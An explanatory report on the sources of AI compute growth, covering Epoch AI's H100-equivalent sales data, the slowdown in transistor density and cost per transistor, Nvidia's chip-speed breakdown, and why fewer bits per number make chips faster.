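# Where growth in AI compute comes from besides smaller transistors

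## What is AI compute, and in what ways can it grow?

AI compute is the arithmetic capacity of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models. For decades computers got faster largely because manufacturers shrank transistors, the tiny switches that make up digital circuits, and so fit more of them on each chip. AI compute has grown much faster than transistors have shrunk. The difference comes from arithmetic with fewer bits per number, chips designed almost solely for AI, greater chip production and a steep rise in spending on hardware. Better algorithms have also let developers do more with the same hardware, but this is progress in software and is not counted here as growth in compute.

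### The arithmetic, and the chips that do it

A neural network, the type of program behind present-day AI, consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in large tables called matrices. To process a word, a computer turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by one matrix after another. To get each number in the output, the computer multiplies every weight in one row of the matrix by the matching number in the list and adds up the results. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, one list takes about 16.8 million multiplications and almost as many additions. Real systems process many lists at once, which means multiplying matrices by matrices. The sums in each multiplication don't depend on one another, so thousands of small circuits can work on them at the same time. Designers therefore give much of an AI chip's silicon to matrix units, circuits that do only this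 multiplying and adding.

In training, developers run the network on examples, measure the error in its outputs, work backwards through the same matrices to find how much each weight contributed to that error, and adjust the weights. They repeat this over enormous quantities of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. It needs no backward pass, but every query requires new computation.

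Engineers count AI compute in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on non-integer numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers.

The logic die in an AI chip is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and supply weights and data fast enough to keep it running. The package holds the dies and memory together. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mounts them on one silicon base using a method it calls CoWoS. HBM is the most expensive of these parts, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most HBM, and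 its supply was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025.

### Units: H100-equivalents, stock and additions

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is a poor measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database compiled from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, measures capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch divides the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch's January 2026 table, Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.3 and its B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, as about 2.5. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules, counts as 0.15. By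 late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia had sold about half of those chips, but they made up over 66% of the computing capacity.

The unit measures only arithmetic speed. Epoch counts Nvidia's H200 as one H100, although the H200 has 141 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB and often does more work. The unit is also based on the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, which real workloads seldom reach.

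Epoch reports both the compute stock, which is all the AI compute in existence, and compute additions, which are the amount newly sold in a quarter or a year. It calculates the stock by adding up sales. It aims to count chips on delivery, which may be some time before they are in use, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. Epoch argues that retirements matter little while sales grow this fast, because the last two years of shipments make up most of the total. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

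The stock of AI compute and the additions to it can grow at different rates. Additions rose 2.9×, from about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million a year later, based on the summed medians in Epoch's January table. Over the same year the stock rose 3.3×, from about 5.0 million to 16.5 million. The stock grew faster because it was still small compared with the year's sales, after a period in which sales had grown even faster. If additions grew at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate would move towards that rate.

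Neither quantity measures how much compute any one developer has. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading AI companies use only part of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their own compute faster than the world total has grown. They cannot do that forever, because once a few companies hold most of the compute, their growth will depend much more on how fast the world adds chips.

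### Two identities for one quantity

Compute additions break down in two ways. The production identity counts the chips that leave the factories:

compute added = chips made × speed per chip

The spending identity counts the money that buyers pay for them:

compute added = dollars spent × compute per dollar

Compute per dollar, or price-performance, is a chip's speed divided by its price. Dollars spent are the number of chips times the price of each. When the two are multiplied, the price cancels and leaves the number of chips times the speed of each, so both identities give the same answer.

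Epoch's estimates for Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025 illustrate this. Nvidia sold about 541,000 of the chips, each equal to about 2.5 H100s, for a total of 1.37 million H100-equivalents. Customers spent about $23.3 billion, at $43,000 a chip, and each million dollars bought roughly 59 H100-equivalents, which gives the same total.

The sources of growth enter these identities in different places:

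| Source of growth | In the production identity | In the spending identity |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transistors | speed per chip | compute per dollar, less the extra cost of the newer process |
| Fewer bits per number | speed per chip | compute per dollar |
| Design for AI only | speed per chip | compute per dollar |
| Custom chips that avoid a supplier's profit margin | little direct effect | compute per dollar |
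| More wafers, HBM and packaging | chips made | dollars spent, and compute per dollar if volume lowers cost |
| Larger hardware budgets | chips made, if factories can respond | dollars spent |

The production identity, which splits compute growth into more chips and better chips, suits a chipmaker's results. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate that shipments of the TPUs Google buys through Broadcom rose about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average chip must therefore have become about 1.2 times as fast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses the same split to project growth of 1.65× a year from production and 1.35× from better chips.

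Price-performance, or computation per dollar, is useful for questions about budgets. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, and Epoch calculates that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch's long-run average, a doubling about every 2.5 years, would give only about a fivefold gain in six years. Number formats probably explain part of the gap. The P100 had no fast 8-bit mode, whereas the H100 does 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed, so comparing each chip at its fastest AI format counts the change of format as part of the H100's improvement. Price-performance figures therefore need to include the number format.

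The spending identity counts only the dollars spent on chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put chip purchases at tens of billions of dollars a quarter, excluding networking equipment and buildings. A company's total capital expenditure on AI will be larger and can grow at a different rate.

### Why investment and production must not be multiplied

A chip sale counts as investment for the buyer and output for the seller. An analyst who finds that spending on chips and production of chips both tripled has therefore measured the same growth twice.

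Nvidia's H100 sales are a useful example because the chip barely changed during the period. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 260,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2023 and 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, which is 3.05 times as many. Compute rose by the same factor. So did spending, from $6.5 billion to $19.8 billion, because Epoch's table uses a constant price of $25,000 per chip. Multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in production would count the same increase twice and give 9.3×, about three times the actual growth in compute.

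Spending and unit sales also overlap because the two series often come from the same evidence. As described in the *Methodology* for its sales database, Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips by splitting Nvidia's reported AI hardware revenue among chip models and dividing each share by that model's average price. Epoch then checks the result against Nvidia's disclosures. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, claimed sales of 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. That is decent agreement for a method of this kind, but because the chip counts are derived from revenue, spending and unit sales are not independent measurements of growth.

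The identities hold by arithmetic, so they cannot show what causes what. Suppose buyers double their budgets in a year when memory makers cannot expand production. Prices double, compute per dollar halves, and the same number of chips is sold, so the amount of compute added does not change. In a year with spare factory capacity, the same doubling of budgets could produce close to twice as many chips. Investment and production each limit the other, and growth in compute depends on whichever limit is tighter.

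### Two meanings of "effective compute"

In this report, "effective compute" means the useful AI work that installed hardware can do at the number formats developers actually use. Some writers also include gains from better algorithms, which are not counted here. H100-equivalents do not fully capture effective compute, because Epoch rates every chip by its 8-bit performance, regardless of the format its owner uses. If a lab switches its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on the same machines, its effective compute rises, but the world's stock in H100-equivalents does not change.

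Estimates of compute growth depend on the workload as well as the number format. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), estimated how much work the world's AI chips could do when running agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. This capacity grew 4.6× in a year, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 and the 90% range as 4.2× to 5.1×. Li's index also accounts for memory size and speed, the links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic. Because it calculates what the hardware could do on one type of task, the 4.6× figure does not apply to training.

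In the broader sense, effective compute includes software. Epoch AI's GATE model, an economic model of AI automation, multiplies hardware by the efficiency of algorithms. If hardware grew 2.5× in a year and better algorithms cut the arithmetic needed for a given result to a third, effective compute in GATE would grow 7.5×. In the sense used here, it would grow 2.5×. Both usages are valid, but treating a figure from GATE as a measure of hardware alone would attribute software gains to chips.

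### How fast the total has grown

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), found that the compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the growth at roughly 6× in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100.

Epoch's figure in January 2026 had been higher, at 3.3× a year with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch presented it as growth in total computing capacity but fitted it to quarterly sales, so it too describes additions. It was higher mainly because of its starting date. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales from 2022 onwards and took the growth rate from its slope, but sales did not grow steadily over that period. The rows of the January table add up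 to about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, a rise of 5.9×, and growth afterwards was much slower. The line averages the 2023 surge with the slower years on either side of it.

A change in coverage probably pushed the January figure up a little too. Epoch had data for Nvidia from 2022 and for Google from late that year, but for Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. It judged the effect minimal because those three made less than 10% of chips in early 2024. Their share appears larger in Epoch's own data, at about 232,000 of the 925,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024, or 25%. Total additions rose 1.7× from the previous quarter, but only 1.3× for Nvidia and Google alone. The 2.5× from 2024 onwards is therefore the better guide to recent growth, because the data include every large designer throughout.

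Whether growth has slowed further since 2024 is unclear. Epoch sees some sign of a further slowdown, though not a statistically significant one, and suggests that sales may have dipped between two generations of chips. Nvidia had booked no revenue from Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, by the end of its quarter in July 2026. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, the first Rubin shipments brought in nearly $20 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Juniewicz and You published the 2.5× figure nearly four weeks before Epoch marked its sales database as updated on 24 November 2026, so the figure still describes a market without Rubin.

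## How much have smaller transistors contributed?

Shrinking transistors is the oldest way to make a chip faster, and it still helps, though much less than it once did. Manufacturers label each generation of the technology, or process node, with a name such as 5 nm or 3 nm. These labels no longer match any physical dimension on the chip, so nodes are better compared by transistors per square millimetre, power and price.

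### What shrinkage once gave

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors let chipmakers fit more of them on a chip while also reducing the cost and power use of each one. Moore's law describes the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. Dennard scaling describes the fall in power use per transistor. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) traces it to a 1974 paper that Robert Dennard of IBM co-authored.

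If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 of the old value, the transistor takes up half the area, can switch 1.4 times as often, and uses about a third of the energy per switch. A square millimetre of chip then holds twice as many transistors and can do nearly three times the work (2 × 1.4). Its power use stays about the same (2 × 1.4 × 0.34 ≈ 1), so it gets no hotter.

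As transistors shrank, engineers eventually could no longer lower the voltage in step with the dimensions, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Heat per square millimetre has climbed since then. According to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a paper on data centres in space, processors at 3 nm and 2 nm seem to be near a thermal limit.

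Power per transistor still falls. TSMC claims a saving of over 30% for N3E, its main 3 nm process, against its 5 nm process N5, and about 36% for the 2 nm process N2P against N3E. Each is roughly half the saving that a full Dennard step gave at the same switching speed. The saving also varies across the chip. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, compares two nodes between which the energy of an arithmetic operation fell 2.1–4.3×. The energy needed to read a small block of on-chip memory fell only 1.3–2.4×, and the energy needed to send a signal down a wire fell less than 2×. AI chips spend much of their energy moving numbers, so a new node cuts their energy use by a smaller fraction than it cuts the energy of arithmetic.

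### Density at 5, 3 and 2 nm

Transistor density is still growing, but more slowly than before. TSMC says that its 7 nm process packed logic, the circuits that compute, three times as densely as its 16 nm process. The step from 7 nm to 5 nm gave about 1.84×, according to TSMC figures reported by the chip-design site SemiWiki. N3E, a 3 nm process, gave about 1.6× over 5 nm. For 2 nm, a 2024 conference abstract on TSMC's *Logic* research page reports a gain of more than 1.15× over 3 nm, and TSMC puts N2P, a later 2 nm process, at around 1.2× over N3E. TSMC began volume production at 3 nm in 2022 and scheduled 2 nm for the second half of 2025, so a gain of 15–20% took about three years. That is 5–6% a year, compared with 41% a year when density doubles every two years.

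The 3×, 1.84× and 1.6× figures are for logic alone, while the 1.15× is for a whole chip. Logic usually shrinks more than the rest of the chip (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025), so the comparison makes the slowdown look a little sharper than it was. SemiWiki criticised TSMC's 2 nm paper as marketing because the paper showed only relative performance and left out transistor spacing and memory cell size.

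Much of the reason is on-chip memory, called SRAM, which holds the numbers a chip is about to use. One SRAM cell stores one bit. TSMC's densest cell measured 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nm. It was still 0.021 at N3E, as WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported, and only slightly smaller, at 0.0199, in the original 3 nm process. A 2025 abstract on TSMC's *Memory* page gives 0.021 again for 2 nm. Memory density did rise 1.1× at 2 nm because, as Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, TSMC cut down the supporting circuits around the cells.

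WikiChip Fuse estimated how the lack of SRAM shrinkage affects a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. At 5 nm, the chip covers 56 mm², and SRAM takes up 22.5% of that area. At 3 nm, based on early and unconfirmed figures, the chip covers 44 mm², but the SRAM does not shrink at all and takes up nearly 30%. The chip is 1.27 times as dense as before, compared with the 1.6 times that TSMC claims for logic. Chips that depend on a lot of on-chip memory, as some AI chips do, benefit the least.

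Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, wrote after the industry's main transistor conference that improvements in scaling, power and cost "have slowed to a crawl". This fits the 2 nm density figures but understates progress on power, where TSMC still claims savings of 30% or more per node.

### The price of a transistor

TSMC does not publish wafer prices. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips built from several dies, uses 0.13 per mm² at 7 nm, 0.25 at 5 nm and 0.29 at 3 nm. If these are in dollars, a 300 mm wafer, with an area of about 70,700 mm², costs roughly $9,200, $17,700 and $20,500 respectively. Press estimates are similar. *ChipletPart* (2025) cites a 2020 report of nearly $17,000 for a 5 nm wafer, and Digital Trends' *TSMC might set up a price hike* gives around $19,500 for 3 nm. The only 2 nm price for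 comparison comes from the investor press. MarketBeat's *TSMC's Price Hikes Could Show Which AI Chip Stocks Have Real Pricing* gives roughly $30,000, 50% above 3 nm.

Dividing the gain in density by the rise in wafer cost shows how many more transistors a dollar buys at each step:

| Step | Density gain | Rise in wafer cost | Transistors per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm to 7 nm | 3× | 2.3× | 1.3× |
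| 7 nm to 5 nm | 1.84× | 1.9× | 0.96× |
| 5 nm to 3 nm | 1.56× to 1.6× | 1.16× to 1.35× | 1.15× to 1.4× |
| 3 nm to 2 nm | 1.15× to 1.2× | 1.5× | 0.77× to 0.8× |

The table is rough. *CATCH* has no 16 nm entry, so the first row uses its cost for 12 nm, a refinement of 16 nm. The wafer costs come from different years, and the calculation ignores yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The table gives a range at 3 nm because estimates differ. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated 56% more density for 35% more money, or about 15% more transistors per dollar, and called that the weakest gain for a major process in more than 50 years. *CATCH* has a smaller price rise, which makes the gain per dollar larger.

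A transistor probably costs 25–30% more at 2 nm than at 3 nm, if MarketBeat's price is right. In that case, a buyer who moves to 2 nm is paying for lower power and a little more speed. Prices are also rising on the older nodes. In July 2026 Reuters, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that TSMC would charge 5–10% more from 2027. By November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that prices across the industry could rise by as much as 20%.

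### Nvidia's thousandfold gain, and who gets the credit

The best-known estimate of what shrinkage has done for AI chips comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, showed the peak inference speed of a single Nvidia chip rising from 3.94 trillion operations a second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100 a decade later. He split the gain into four factors, which multiply to 1,000:

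| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits down to 8 | 16× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× |
| Process, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5× |
| Sparsity | 2× |

The 16× figure is probably based on energy. StatNano (2023) reports Dally's explanation that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. By that rule, multiplying numbers with a quarter of the bits would take a sixteenth of the energy. Complex instructions let a chip do a whole small matrix multiplication on one command, which spreads the work of fetching and decoding the command over many calculations. Sparsity means skipping weights that developers have set to zero.

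This account comes from the manufacturer and concerns peak speed. The figure of 4,000 trillion operations per second assumes that developers have set half of the weights to zero in a pattern the chip can exploit. Without that assumption, the H100 reaches 2,000 trillion, so the gain for ordinary dense arithmetic is about 500×.

Published speeds give a different split. Epoch AI's table of chip specifications lists the K20X at 3.9 trillion 32-bit operations a second and the H100 at 67 trillion, a 17× rise in the same number format. The H100's 8-bit matrix units are about 30 times as fast as its 32-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), and sparsity doubles that speed. Multiplying 17 by 30 by 2 gives roughly 1,000, the same total as Dally's, but here a factor of 17 comes from gains unrelated to the number format.

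The K20X has about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, by the usual counts, which is more than eleven times as many. Some of that increase came from a larger die, but most of it must have come from density, since TSMC's density figures for logic alone multiply to about 5.5× between 16 nm and 5 nm, before counting the step from 28 nm to 16 nm. Dally's 2.5× therefore cannot include the extra transistors. A reader commenting below Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* (2023) made this objection, arguing that 2.5× covers only the higher clock speed. That reading is a guess, because Dally did not define the figure on his slides, but the point about density holds either way.

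The extra transistors made room for improvements that Dally credits to design. Nvidia could give the H100 large matrix units because a 5 nm die had space for them. The better process and the better design produced that gain together, so arithmetic alone can't divide it between them.

Two correct calculations can credit smaller transistors with different shares of the same speedup, depending on which change is counted first. Suppose an old chip has 100 blocks of circuitry, of which 90 do general work that customers still need and 10 do arithmetic. A new process fits 1,000 blocks into the same area. If the designers copy the old layout ten times, arithmetic speed rises 10×. If they keep the 90 general blocks and use the other 910 for arithmetic, it rises 91×. An analyst who counts the new process first credits it with 10× and the new design with 9.1×. An analyst who counts the design first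 credits the process with all 91×, because the old chip has no free blocks and the new design would gain nothing on it.

Real chips are less extreme, but the choice of order still changes the answer a lot. Factors multiply, so the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms, which add. On that scale, Dally's 2.5× is about 13% of a thousandfold gain, and the 17× is about 41%. The 17× overstates the contribution of smaller transistors in one way, because it includes the larger die, higher power and better circuit design, but understates it in another, because 32-bit speed doesn't reflect the transistors that Nvidia used for matrix units.

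At the conference where it presented its 2 nm process, the chip foundry TSMC claimed a gain of more than 140× in energy-efficient computing from 28 nm to 2 nm, SemiWiki reported. TSMC's figure covers two more nodes than Dally's comparison and measures efficiency instead of speed, so the two don't strictly conflict. But the gap between 2.5× and 140× is far too wide for two generations of shrinkage to explain, and each company's figure favors its own part of the work.

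### Speed at a fixed number format

Another approach is to measure how fast chips improve at a fixed number format. Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI hardware in 16-bit arithmetic has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, with a similar trend at 32 bits. Over ten years, that is about a 22× increase. This figure excludes the gains from switching to shorter formats, so it is the better guide to what chipmakers would have achieved without them.

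The 2.3-year doubling is close to the pace of Moore's law, as Epoch AI noted in 2023. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on software for simulating plasma near black holes, gives a slightly faster rate for graphics chips between 2006 and 2023, about 40% a year, and ties it to their growing transistor counts. Epoch credits the fixed-format trend to specialised design for AI as well as to better manufacturing. For the H100, its 16-bit series uses the speed of the general-purpose circuits, 130 trillion operations a second, although the matrix units reach 990 trillion at 16 bits. For Nvidia's newer B200, the same series uses the matrix-unit speed of 2,200 trillion. This switch adds some of the gain from matrix units to the trend, which excludes only changes of format.

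Chips also contain more hardware than they used to. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that launch prices rose 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025. Part of that increase is profit margin, and part pays for extra silicon, memory and packaging, which make a chip faster without smaller transistors.

Judging by recent nodes, smaller transistors probably can't sustain the trend in speed by themselves. At 36% a year, speed rises 2.5× in three years, but density rose by at most 1.2× in the three years from 3 nm to 2 nm. Higher clock speeds add perhaps another 1.15×, so the rest has to come from more silicon per chip and from design. Compute additions have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, so even if smaller transistors accounted for the entire 36%, other sources would have to supply a factor of 1.8 every year.

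## Why does a chip run faster with fewer bits per number?

Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes less circuitry and wiring than multiplying two 32-bit numbers, so the same area of silicon can do more multiplications each second, even without smaller transistors. Shorter numbers are less precise, but AI models tolerate a lot of rounding.

### How a chip stores a number

Most AI arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base 2. The number 5.3 equals 1.325 × 2², and a chip stores it as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa (the fraction after the leading 1). In BF16, a 16-bit format from Google, the sign takes one bit, the exponent eight and the mantissa seven.

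The number 5.3 equals 1.325 × 2². Its sign bit is 0, which means positive. The exponent is 2, but the chip adds 127 to every exponent so that it can also store negative ones, and writes 129, or 10000001 in binary. The leading 1 in 1.325 is always there, so the chip doesn't store it. The seven mantissa bits store the remaining 0.325 in 128ths. It comes to 41.6 of them, which the chip rounds to 42, or 0101010. Reading the number back gives (1 + 42/128) × 4 = 5.3125.

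The exponent bits set how large or small a number can be, and the mantissa bits set how finely the format can distinguish neighbouring values. The table follows 5.3 through the common formats:

| Format | Bits | Sign / exponent / mantissa | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Largest rounding error | 5.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.000006% | 5.3000002 |
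| TF32 | 19 | 1 / 8 / 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.05% | 5.3008 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.00006 | 0.05% | 5.3008 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.4% | 5.3125 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 6% | 5.5 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.00006 | 11% | 5.0 |
| INT8 | 8 | whole number | 127 steps | one step | half a step | 5.291 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 1 | 20% | 6 |

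The names in brackets give the layout, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. The errors are the worst case for values between the two limits. Below the lower limit, a format can still represent some values, but with less precision. FP16 reaches down to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, according to WikiChip, a reference site on processors.

INT8 has no exponent. It holds whole numbers from −128 to 127, and software chooses the size of one step for each group of values. If the largest value in a group is 8, a step is 8/127, or about 0.063, and 5.3 is stored as 84 steps, or 5.291, which is closer than either FP8 format gets. But INT8's steps are the same size throughout the group, so a value of 0.05 becomes one whole step, an error of 26%. E4M3 would store it to within 2% because floating-point steps are smaller for smaller values.

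FP4 can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Software therefore gives small groups of FP4 numbers a common scale, much as it does for INT8. *MFSA* (Wang, Bishop and Li, 2026) describes an industry standard in which 32 values share an 8-bit scale, adding a quarter of a bit to each.

### What a multiplication costs

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit combines the signs, adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. The first two steps need little circuitry. The third works like long multiplication on paper. The circuit multiplies every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other, then adds up the rows. Doubling the number of bits in each mantissa quadruples the number of these small products.

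Counting the leading 1, an FP32 mantissa is 24 bits wide, so multiplying two of them takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. FP16 needs 121, BF16 needs 64, E4M3 needs 16 and FP4 needs 4. The sizes of actual multipliers follow these counts fairly closely. Wang and Kanwar (2019), in *BFloat16*, put Google's BF16 multiplier at about half the size of an FP16 one and an eighth the size of an FP32 one.

Exponent bits take much less chip area and energy than mantissa bits. *MIAO* (2026) tested this in a small matrix unit's accumulator, the circuit that keeps the running total. Cutting the accumulator's mantissa from seven bits to five shrank the array by 12.7% and its energy use by 13.9%. Cutting the exponent from eight bits to five saved only 2.6% of the area and 0.9% of the energy.

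Energy also falls steeply, though not quite with the square. Mark Horowitz's 2014 figures, reproduced by Vivienne Sze, an engineer who works on efficient computing, put an FP32 multiplication at 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), an FP16 multiplication at 1.1 and an 8-bit integer multiplication at 0.2.

In the same figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small on-chip memory and 640 from main memory, so moving numbers takes more energy than multiplying them. This is also true of newer chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates about 0.15 picojoules for an FP16 operation and 0.6 for sending one bit across a chip. Sending a 16-bit number that far would take 9.6 picojoules, or 64 times as much as the arithmetic. Chips limit this energy use by using each number many times once it has arrived. The energy to move a number and the space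 to store it are proportional to its length, so halving the bits halves both.

Storing numbers in fewer bits can speed up a program even when its matrix multiplications stay the same. Google's matrix units always multiplied in BF16. When Google also kept values in BF16 outside those units, its reference models ran 4% to 47% faster, and 13.9% faster on average, according to Wang and Kanwar.

### Why half the bits gives double the speed

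Halving the bits per number usually lets a chip do twice as many multiplications per second, although the gain ought to be roughly fourfold if a multiplier's area shrinks with the square of the mantissa's length. The gain is smaller mainly because the multipliers have to receive their inputs, and the same wiring can deliver only twice as many numbers when each is half the size.

A circuit built for FP32 takes in two 32-bit numbers at each step and multiplies their mantissas on a grid of 24 × 24 cells. An FP16 mantissa fits in 12 bits, so the grid has room for four FP16 multiplications of 12 × 12 cells each. But four multiplications need eight separate 16-bit numbers, or 128 bits of input, and the circuit has wires for only 64. It therefore does two FP16 multiplications per step and leaves half of the grid idle. With FP8 it does four and uses a quarter of the grid. *DHFP-PE* (2026) similarly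 splits a 4 × 4 multiplier into two 2 × 2 ones and switches off the cells that would have mixed the two.

Adding wires would take more area and energy, because wires, registers and memory ports all use both in proportion to the bits they carry. Moving data already uses more energy than the arithmetic does.

The other reason is that a multiplier is only part of the circuit. *TransDot* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the multiplier takes up about 30% of the area of a widely used open-source arithmetic unit, so even removing it entirely would shrink the unit by a factor of only 1.4. Much of the remaining area is used for addition. To add two floating-point numbers, a circuit must shift one of them until their exponents match, and then often shift the result back. The engineer who blogs as michalpitr built a BF16 unit in which the multiplier took about 680 logic gates and the two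 shifters took 760 (*The Missing 2x*).

The adding circuits don't shrink with the inputs, because each output of a matrix multiplication sums thousands of products and small rounding errors accumulate. Chips therefore multiply in a short format and usually keep the running total in FP32. This requires a lot of extra circuitry for FP8 in particular. According to *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023), a multiply-and-add unit for E4M3, an FP8 format, needs 53% more gates than an INT8 one if it adds in 16 bits, and 183% more if it adds in 32.

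Detailed designs show the doubling clearly. In the *MFSA* paper, Wang and colleagues laid out a small matrix unit of 256 cells and simulated it on data from a real language model:

| Input format | Trillion operations a second | Power | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.5 | 1.89 W | 3.68 pJ |
| BF16 | 1.0 | 1.85 W | 1.80 pJ |
| FP8 | 2.0 | 1.85 W | 0.90 pJ |
| FP4 | 4.1 | 1.85 W | 0.45 pJ |

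Power hardly changes, which matters for a chip that already runs as hot as its cooling allows. *TransDot* also reports that without packing, when the unit handled one FP16 number at a time in place of one FP32 number, it ran no faster and saved only 26% of the energy. When it handled two at a time, it ran twice as fast and used about half the energy per operation.

So a chip gets this doubling only if its designers build for it. Google's TPU v4 ran INT8 and BF16 at the same speed because it used the same 8 × 8 multiplier for both and left half the input wires empty in INT8. Michalpitr's fix adds a second multiplier and a wider adder, which increased the gate count by a little over 20% and doubled INT8 speed. In the comparison by Wang, Bishop and Li, Tesla's Dojo chip runs FP8 no faster than BF16. Amazon's Trainium3 runs 8-bit numbers with shared scales four times as fast as BF16, but gets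 no faster at 4 bits.

Programs also lose some of the gain. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on one research chip reached 89% of the chip's peak speed with 64-bit numbers, but only 66% of its higher 8-bit peak, because short formats need extra steps to combine the packed totals and convert the results. The eightfold increase in peak speed therefore made the multiplication only about six times faster.

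### The H100, step by step

Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists 67 trillion operations a second in plain FP32. For the matrix units it lists 989 trillion in TF32, 1,979 in FP16 and 3,958 in both FP8 and INT8, each with an asterisk. A footnote in Nvidia's datasheet gives the condition: these speeds assume sparsity, and are half as high without it. The ordinary speeds are thus 495 trillion in TF32, 989 in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. (The figure 1,979 on the product page stands beside FP16, which is easy to misread.)

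| Step | Trillion operations a second | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, general circuits | 67 | |
| TF32, matrix units | 495 | 7.4× |
| FP16, matrix units | 989 | 2× |
| FP8, matrix units | 1,979 | 2× |

The whole gain is about 30×, of which 7.4× arrives with the matrix units and 4× with shorter numbers.

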